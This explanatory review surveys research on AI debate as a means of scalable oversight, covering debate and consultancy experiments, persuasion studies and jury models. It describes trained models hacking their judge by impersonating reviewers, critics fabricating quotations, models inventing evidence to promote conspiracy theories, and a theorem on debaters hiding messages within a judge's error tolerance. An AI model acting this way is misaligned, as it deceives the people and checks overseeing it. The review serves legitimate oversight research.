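Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants given the same kind of training raised their win rate from 36% to 50%, but the judge was no more accurate with them than before.

Debaters and consultants could both show the judge verified quotations. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words than untrained ones, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. Trained consultants also nearly always repeated in their second speech what they had quoted in the first. The researchers suggest that a debater who makes a bare assertion is likely to lose because it looks weak beside an opponent's well-supported argument, while a consultant has no opponent and so has less reason to quote evidence.

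The consultants also seem to have learned what appealed to one particular judge. When a different model served as judge, the correlation between its verdicts and the first judge's was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

There is less evidence that debaters learned to refute each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after reading two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% after reading a single consultant. Most of the improvement over a single consultant therefore came from reading evidence for both answers.

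In Radhakrishnan's experiment, by contrast, the debaters quoted roughly the same amount throughout training. That may be why their greater skill didn't help his judge, but the experiments also used different models, judges and numbers of rounds.

### A critic in the training loop

Debaters in those experiments had to defend whichever answer they were given, and the aim was to improve the judge's verdict. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues, who had earlier compared debate with consultancy, tested debate for its original purpose of training a model to give better answers.

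A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition mathematics in two roles, with different instructions for each. As the proposer, it wrote a solution. As the critic, it read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout. It read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was correct. In both roles, the trained model could reason before writing, but the judge did not see that reasoning.

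The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The reward did not depend on the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained a proposer without a critic on the same judge's verdicts, and another on the correct answers.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
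|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the problems, fewer than the model it helped to train.

The two-point difference at the peak matters less than what happened afterwards. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's reliability, measured as the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, declined steadily. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak. Nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked on a task with no answer key, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than one that lets it fall.

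Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments as though they came from the judge or another reviewer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. It also used a more authoritative tone and sometimes called a difficult problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't learn to impersonate the judge or other reviewers, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called the problem flawed.

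Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. A model that learns more slowly would take longer to start hacking the judge, so comparing at the same training step makes debate look somewhat better than it should. They also pooled three runs without a critic and four with a critic, but had only one run on correct answers.

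Asking the judge to choose between two solutions to the same problem was no substitute for giving it a critique, and judge hacking set in faster. Critics that did not train alongside the proposer helped no more than having no critic. This contrasts with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N study, where optimising the critic made no measurable difference, and it suggests that a critic has to adapt as the proposer's tricks change.

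One side result is a reason to be cautious about persuasion that transfers well. Reward from the AI judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than reward for correct answers did. Kenton and colleagues think this may be because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. The persuasion prompts that Reedi and colleagues evolved may have transferred well partly for the same reason.

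### Critics that hack the judge

The critic is also trained on the judge's verdict, and it gets no reward for admitting that a solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues told it to act as an honest broker and confirm good solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like critics told to attack. Some of its objections were sound, such as pointing out that the proposer had skipped a step. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, or demands for a verdict, written in bold type and capital letters.

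In early experiments without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to prefer longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic defeats every solution, the proposer can't learn which ones were right. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, restored the balance between proposer and critic, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers expect debate training to normally result in judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

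They are less troubled by a critic that lies, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. This makes sense as long as the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 90% of a model's solutions are right, and without a critic the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A critic that attacks everything might cut those rates to 50% and 10%. The gap between them would grow from 30 points to 40, giving the proposer a stronger incentive to be right. But the judge's accuracy would fall from 85% to 54%, which would leave anyone who relied on its verdicts much worse off.

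Something like this seems to have happened in another experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters debated easier mathematics problems before a weaker judge. Its solutions became more accurate, but its critics increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with extra turns, critics learned to agree with a solution at first and condemn it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of these problems, which left critics few real errors to find.

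In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics on a fixed set of solutions. A critic trained only to say whether each solution was right learned to do so reasonably well. But a critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's decisions were too erratic or too hard to change.

The worst behaviour appeared with a weakened judge, which had its private reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than fifty words. The critic relied mainly on bluffing. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and brought the proposer's accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge and no reply. But the proposer was learning to use capital letters and accusations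 in its replies, as well as to correct the critic's false claims.

Unlike the juror in the Old Bailey trials, this judge could see both the problem and the solution, which was all it needed to expose what the critic had made up. Khan and colleagues used a program to search their stories for quoted phrases. A similar search of the solution would have caught the invented quotations without requiring the program to understand any mathematics.

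## Do judges resist persuasive falsehoods they cannot check?

A judge who cannot check a claim might still reject it because it sounds implausible or because the speaker seems too keen. Several large experiments show how well people do this when a single AI system tries to change their minds and nobody argues back, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. Most of these experiments also measured attitude change (how far people's opinions moved) rather than judge accuracy.

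### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. Each person then chatted with a language model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In all but one version of the experiment, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence. An automatic fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the correct conclusion.

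| Model | Arguing for: belief rose by | Arguing against: belief fell by | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

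When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, and among the newer models Claude did better on the false side and Gemini on the true side. More lying did not mean more persuasion either, since Gemini made the largest share of false claims but was the least effective of the three newer models at promoting conspiracies.

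These figures measure belief, but averaging them shows how a consultant assigned a side at random would affect a group. In the first row, average belief in the conspiracy would rise by (13.6 − 12.1) / 2 = 0.75 points. Many people would have changed their opinions considerably, but the group would be about as accurate as before.

People had little warning from the conversations that the model might be misleading them. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the strength of the model's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among those who heard the case against. They also said the model gave them more new information, and they found it less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model may have seemed less adversarial because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model arguing for the theory was agreeing with them.

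People showed some signs of resistance. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a conspiracy moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the last experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a conspiracy cut the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points. The researchers think people are more careful about what they say in public than what they believe. A judge who has to answer for a verdict might be similarly careful, but this experiment did not test verdicts.

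A fourth new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, is missing from the table because it mostly refused to promote conspiracies. It tried to in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The model's refusals protected the listeners, who did not need to resist anything.

### Telling the model to be accurate

The third row of the table shows the results when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model lost well over half of its power to promote conspiracies but remained about as good at arguing against them. Averaged over both sides, belief in the conspiracies fell by about 3 points, so even assigning sides at random would have made the group slightly more accurate.

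Part of this came from disobedience. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o should have promoted a conspiracy, it did not try. It often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it kept 64% of the effect it had when it was free to lie. (How true statements can support a false conclusion is a subject of its own.)

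Verified evidence in a debate imposes a similar rule, but something other than the debater enforces it. Here the model itself determined what was accurate, and a deceptive model could have ignored the instruction.

The experiment also included something like a rebuttal. After hearing the case for a conspiracy, people read a notice that the AI might have lied to them. They then talked to a second model, which had the whole transcript and the first model's instructions and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against a conspiracy also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low.

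A well-informed reply therefore removed the effect of the falsehoods and preserved the effect of the truth, as a debate is supposed to do. But the correcting model had no reason to mislead, and its reply followed a warning about the first speaker. In a debate, no such warning comes before the honest debater's argument, and the opponent can accuse the honest debater of lying.

### Persuading with many claims

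*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied what makes models persuasive and how that affects their accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured how far opinions moved relative to those of people who had no such conversation, and used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

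Of the eight strategies tested, the most effective was telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. But models that gave more facts got a larger share of them wrong. The share of accurate claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% with other strategies to 62% with the facts-and-evidence strategy. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

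The researchers also used a form of best-of-N. They trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies at every turn. With two open models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive, added about one claim per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

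Khan and colleagues used the same kind of selection with the opposite side effect: their optimised debaters quoted more verified evidence. Their scoring model had labels showing which quotations were genuine. The people whose reactions trained Hackenburg and colleagues' scoring model had no such labels, so a false claim could help a reply as much as a true one. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the labels caused the difference, and a drop of 2.2 points is small. Still, the drop is what one would expect if selection favours whatever looks like evidence to the listener.

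Lying does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims, and they did not make the models less persuasive.

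### Out-talking the experts

The number of claims also seems to explain why AI now persuades better than skilled people. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the human side included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

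The human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its claims dropped from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it vanished. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. These are correlations between group averages, so they do not show how much any single claim contributes. The length limit also changed other things besides the number of claims.

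After each conversation, participants said whether they thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with the actual share of inaccurate claims. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline matters for politics, but it does little to protect debate judges, who give their verdicts straight away.

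These two studies concerned policy opinions with no answer key, so they can't show whether people became more or less accurate. They also can't show what an opponent would have changed. In a debate, both speakers are AI systems with the same word limit, so neither can win simply by writing more. An opponent can also point out false claims that the listener would miss, but it needs room to do so. A speaker who makes 37 claims in one conversation leaves far more to refute than a debater limited to 100 words, so short limits help the side that has to reply.

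### Adding an opponent

An experiment by Carro and colleagues directly tested debate with unverified claims, and people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debaters had three turns of 100 words each to argue about topics such as mirror life or 3D-printing organs. Their prompts gave them no source text, quotation tool or search engine, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

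The debaters could still mention facts that a reader might know. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the truthful side said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the United States banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Nothing on the screen showed which account was right, so readers could only compare the two with each other and with what they remembered.

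Two other groups read the same kind of debate and then discussed the question, either with other people or with two language models. The accuracy figures below predate that discussion, so they measure only the effect of the debate.

| Procedure | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
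| Debate, then discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The headline gain of 16 points comes from the debate group that started lowest, the only one of the three whose gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, 324 people read a debate, and the share who answered correctly rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people correcting a mistake and only 25 abandoning a right answer. This gain of 10 points is probably a better estimate, and it is based on more evidence.

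Consultancy changed more minds. In that group, 43% of people switched their answer, compared with 25% in the first debate group, but they switched about equally often in each direction. They also became more confident, going from 57% to 73% on average, while their accuracy dropped slightly. This matches the pattern Costello and colleagues found when models were free to lie. A single persuasive speaker moved people a long way, and it made little difference whether the speaker was right. (Khan and colleagues' consultants did better than this with human judges, but they could show verified quotations.)

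Judges' confidence after a debate was a more useful signal of whether they were right. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. In Khan and colleagues' debates, where judges could rely on verified quotations, judges at least that confident were right 94% of the time. The questions, models and judges all differed, so the gap only suggests that confidence is a better signal when judges have verified evidence.

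Letting people vote or talk after a debate improved accuracy little. Carro and colleagues took majority votes from groups of three judges who had read the same debate, and these votes were right 62.5% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Discussion among people left accuracy almost unchanged from its level after the debate.

Debate could help here because the judges knew a few things and the debater on the false side had to defend a broad claim. These conditions were milder than the worst case of cheap talk.

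The debaters were also ordinary models that had been prompted to treat winning as the main objective and never concede, but had not been trained to win. As with the Old Bailey prosecutor, reinforcement learning on a listener's approval can greatly increase the number of claims a model invents. Carro and colleagues' result therefore applies to debaters who lie when told to, and may not hold for debaters who have learned from thousands of verdicts which lies persuade judges.

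### Judges who already hold a view

Carro and colleagues first asked participants about the general topic, which let them separate those who started with a false belief from those who started with a true one. In the first debate group, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% among participants with a false starting belief, and from 62% to 70% among those with a true one. Debate corrected many of the participants who started with a false belief, but more than half of them still gave the wrong answer afterwards.

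The researchers chose obscure topics so that these beliefs would be weak. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people have firmer views, and recruited judges with mainstream beliefs as well as sceptics. Their debaters could refer to evidence, but the judges saw only the debaters' account of it, not the underlying articles. Debate still produced better judgements than consultancy. According to Carro and colleagues, people gained less from debate than in their own experiment, but Rahman and colleagues' judges also started from a higher level.

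The arguments in this experiment were full of evidence, but judges could not check it. A judge who reads that a clinical trial found no effect learns something only if the trial exists and found that. Only the opposing debater could object if such a claim was false, so the experiment tests judges on unverified claims.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the procedure with model judges on 184 claims about climate change. About four-fifths of those claims were true, so a judge that accepted every claim would have been right about 80% of the time. Accuracy on that set is therefore weak evidence about debate unless it exceeds 80%.

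### Model judges

People did better than several of the models that judged the same kind of debates. The most worrying case in Carro and colleagues' study is Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read a debate, as it abandoned many answers it had gotten right. Accuracy also fell for the other two small open models, but those drops could be due to chance. For larger models, accuracy mostly changed little. GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse after debates and fell further after a consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

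Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so repeating them in a debate could add little. A weak judge has more to gain but may be unable to tell which side's claimed facts are true.

The researchers also instructed some model judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic, again with mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward its assigned belief, with accuracy rising from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and falling from 13% to 8% when it was false. The instructions told the judge to respond from its assigned perspective but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Some of these results may reflect how each model reconciled those two instructions rather than how easily a debate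 could persuade it.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

If unverified debate favours the truth, it may be because models are worse at defending what they think is false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an earlier study by Carro and several of the same researchers, tested this on questions of opinion. The researchers asked four models about 300 dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across different wordings. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

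All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own position, but the judge may explain this as much as the debaters do. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge gave the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing and whichever side each had taken. The researchers conclude that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge shares the debaters' opinions, a model defending its own view will win more often even if it argues no better, because the judge already agrees with it.

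In a second test, GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, one for the model's own position and one against it, without knowing which was which. Here, by contrast, it usually judged that the argument against the model's belief was clearer, was more relevant and offered more evidence. Since the questions had no correct answers, neither test could show whether the advantage of sincerity makes a judge more accurate. They do show that a model can produce good-looking evidence for a position it rejects.

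Before some debates, the researchers also described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own position and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely did so without a description of the judge. The opponent then had to defend the other side, which the original rules of debate do not require.

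## Can true evidence still mislead a judge?

GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when researchers told it to make only accurate claims. A speaker can mislead without inventing anything, by leaving out a fact that changes the meaning of another or by drawing a bad inference from true facts. A program that checks quotations against a text won't detect either problem.

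### The missing line

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether an inspector's report found a town's bridge safe for lorries. The judge cannot read the report, which says: "The deck will carry a ten-tonne lorry. This assumes that the council replaces four corroded hangers, which it has refused to do." The correct answer is therefore no.

The debater for yes quotes the first sentence and stops. The debater for no quotes another page, where the inspector mentions rust on the east side. Both quotations are genuine, and the software marks them as verified. The judge picks yes because the first quotation answers the question directly, while the second only sounds worrying.

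The debater arguing for "no" could have corrected the misleading impression by quoting the second sentence. This works only if the debater notices the omission and has a turn left to point it out, and the judge sees why the extra sentence matters. If those three conditions are met 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the correction works only about half the time. Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote simultaneously, so even a perfect debater could not have answered a quotation that first appeared in the last round.

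An omission is harder to repair when it is spread across a document. Suppose the report covers 12 inspections, the bridge failed nine and passed three, and each debater has room for three quotations. The judge sees three passes and three failures. The honest debater can say that the bridge failed nine of the 12, but the liar can say that it passed nine, and the quotations are consistent with both claims. With room for a fourth quotation, the honest debater would win by showing a fourth failure, since a bridge that passed nine of the 12 could have failed only three.

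A complete quotation can also report something false. In the detective story "Our Quarterback Is Missing", a high-school football star disappears, and his mother says that the lunch she packed him was still on the kitchen counter that afternoon. A debater arguing that he staged his disappearance could quote her word for word, but she is lying. She has locked him in a room to keep him from playing, and the lunch is in his locker at school. To refute her, the other debater has to find the passage about the locker and show that it contradicts her.

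### Swaying a verdict without changing the facts

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used that story and three others to test whether presentation alone can sway a judge. One language model accused the real culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. Each model gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers told both models not to invent facts or bring in outside evidence, but no quotation tool enforced this. The judges had not read the stories.

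The researchers wrote one plain debate per story, then made versions in which one side used a style designed to exploit a known bias in human judgement. They altered the side accusing the culprit as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect. This produced 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus if their verdict was correct.

| Bias | What the altered side did | Shift towards that side, in points |
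|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and gave an extra reason | 11.1 |
| Anchoring | Moved earlier information around, to exploit the pull of what people hear first | 9.2 |
| Pro-jargon | Used technical or legalistic language that added nothing | 7.2 |
| Fallacy oversight | Used flawed reasoning, such as a straw man or a false choice between two options | 7.1 |

Together, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. None of the four types of change had a statistically significant effect alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that rhetoric matters, but it doesn't show which kind matters most.

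The figure is for rhetoric that had already been screened. Six language models first judged every altered debate, and the researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. A wordier speech picked at random might have a smaller effect, but a debater trained on thousands of human verdicts might find rhetoric that has a larger one.

How a shift of 8.6 points affects judges' accuracy depends on which debater uses these techniques. Accuracy falls by roughly that much if only the liar uses them, and rises if only the honest debater does. If both do, the effects may largely cancel out.

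Liu and colleagues conclude that debate is vulnerable even when an opponent can respond, but the opponents in their study couldn't respond to the rhetoric. The researchers altered each debate by rewriting one side's argument and rebuttal and leaving the other side's speeches unchanged, so when a speaker committed a fallacy, the opponent's reply had been written for a version without it. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of style, but it removed the protection that debate is supposed to offer. Debaters also could not introduce new evidence in their rebuttals, so under these rules the debater in the bridge example could not have quoted the missing sentence.

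Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than any the rhetoric made. However, that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so some of the gap may come from the stories themselves.

Only 30% of people correctly identified the side altered with rhetoric, and 11% identified the type of bias. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a speaker they have already rejected.

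People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This too is only a correlation, so a useful next experiment would test whether judges do better when told to look for physical evidence first.

### A correct verdict with a hidden message

A debate that ends in the right verdict can still influence a judge in ways nobody checks. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debate is not about the cause, but many true facts could show that the bridge is unsafe, and the debater can choose the ones that hint at neglect.

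They proved a version of this for a mathematical model of debate that treats a long argument as a series of *T* random steps, each with outcome 0 or 1. At each step, one debater states the probability of a 1, and a random draw with that probability determines the outcome. If the opponent challenges the stated probability, the judge estimates the true one from samples and rules against the debater if the stated figure is off by 1/(4*d*) or more, where *d* is larger when the final answer is more sensitive to errors along the way. The judge has to allow some error because even an honest debater can only estimate these probabilities.

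A debater can use that tolerance to send a hidden message, such as the answer to another yes-or-no question. It adds a small amount Δ to every figure if the answer is yes and subtracts Δ if it is no. Holland and colleagues proved that as long as Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), an honest opponent's challenges barely affect the debater's chance of winning, which stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it would be if every figure were exact. The information about the other question grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the transcript reveals most of the answer.

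Coin tosses show why the signal builds up. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, 100 tosses reveal very little, because the bias adds one head on average and luck typically moves the total by about five. In 10,000 tosses, the bias adds 100 heads on average and luck typically moves the total by about 50, so the total looks suspicious even though no single toss does.

The theorem applies to very long computations. In this model *d* is at least 150, so Δ must be below 1/2,400, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. Constants in proofs like this one are often loose, so the real number might be much smaller, but the result is weak evidence about a debate with three short rounds. It also measures how much the transcript reveals rather than what a judge comes to believe, and a human judge might never notice the signal. The bridge example is easier to imagine in practice than the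 theorem, but it is an illustration and not an experiment.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also propose letting the opponent challenge a pattern as well as a single figure. If the debater's figures lean in the same direction over the last *W* steps, the judge averages the errors, so that random errors cancel out and the bias remains. This detects a bias of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. A debater with that much bias wins at most one time in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

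The judge has to check 256 steps to catch a bias at the edge of the safe range, 1/(16*d*), and 1,024 steps to catch one half that size. These checks use up the judge's time, which debate is meant to save. The test also detects only errors that lean one way, so a debater could pass by erring up and down in a prearranged pattern that averages out to zero.

### Evidence that judges find for themselves

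Judges can also select evidence badly even when no debater is involved. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation to or from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online, or about 16 hours per person in total. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

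GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them, so they were no more accurate than if they had agreed with the model every time.

The research usually made people more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong, though less so in that case. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. One participant who accepted a wrong answer said that nothing in the research had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

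Finding no contradiction should raise confidence only slightly if a contradiction would have been hard to find. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and a search never contradicts a right answer. If the search exposes 80% of wrong answers, finding nothing raises the chance that the answer is right to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2), or 94%. If it exposes only 20% of them, the chance rises to 79%. These participants were probably closer to the second case, because when GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

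A good opponent could change that, because an expert's failure to refute an answer is much better evidence than a layperson's failure to find anything against it. Recchia and colleagues tried a very simple version of debate, without several turns, in an earlier experiment in which 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read a short argument for each answer. The arguments may have helped a little, but people still did no better than the model they were meant to check.

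The researchers recommend this as a harder test for any method of oversight. In the usual consultancy comparison, the consultant is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees does badly. A real model will usually be right, and a judge who knows that has good reason to trust it and may stop looking for its mistakes.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that language models' own beliefs affect their scores, including when they judge debates. The models could score a bare assertion higher than a well-made argument for the opposing view.

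### Planning for a judge who makes mistakes

Asking the judge more than once can compensate for random mistakes. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because debaters can learn where the judge makes them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that debate had made a system safe, lists protection against systematic human error as an open problem.

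In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025), the lead author of the original debate proposal, suggests a way to tolerate some of these errors. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may also replace the judge's answers with his own on up to a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive that many mistakes, no matter which questions they affect.

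For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions that the judge might have to answer, and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's case depends on one answer, Bob overrules it and she loses. If she has 21 separate pieces of support and needs only a majority of them, Bob can remove ten and she still wins with 11. Under this rule, Alice must build a case that doesn't depend on any single judgement, such as whether one quotation means what it seems to mean.

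It also makes some true statements impossible to defend. If only eight of the 1,000 questions are about the bridge, Bob can overrule all eight, and Alice will lose however good her evidence is. A comment on Irving's post raises this objection with an example from computer science.

Irving also points out that the 1% has to be 1% of some particular set of questions. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters don't ask normal questions, and they may learn to steer every debate towards that 1%. The developers can see which questions the debaters raise, but they can't assume that the judge is as reliable on those as on everyday ones.

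It is also unclear how to choose ε. In the comments, the writer Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions with no answer key. One suggestion was to compare the judge with teams of experts who have more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly. That would give about as much protection as possible while keeping the system useful, but it might not be enough. The proposal is still theoretical, and Irving reports no experiment.

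### Juries

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has proposed using several judges instead of one. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps if its members have different blind spots. If they share a bias, voting can make the result worse.

The reasoning goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem. If every juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows. If independent jurors are more likely to be wrong than right, adding jurors makes the majority less reliable. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors and systematic biases can also weaken or reverse the advantage of a majority vote.

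The rhetoric in the detective stories can illustrate this. Suppose each juror is right 55% of the time in a plain debate, and the liar's rhetoric lowers that by 8.6 percentage points, to 46.4%. Assume also that the jurors' mistakes are independent apart from this shared bias.

| Jurors | Majority is right, plain debate | Majority is right, liar uses rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 46% |
| 3 | 57% | 45% |
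| 11 | 63% | 40% |
| 101 | 84% | 23% |

The rhetoric lowers a single judge's accuracy by 9 points and that of a jury of 101 by about 61. A bias that makes each juror only slightly worse than a coin toss makes a large jury wrong most of the time. The jury's drop would be smaller if the jurors' remaining mistakes were also correlated. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, a jury of any size would be as accurate as one juror.

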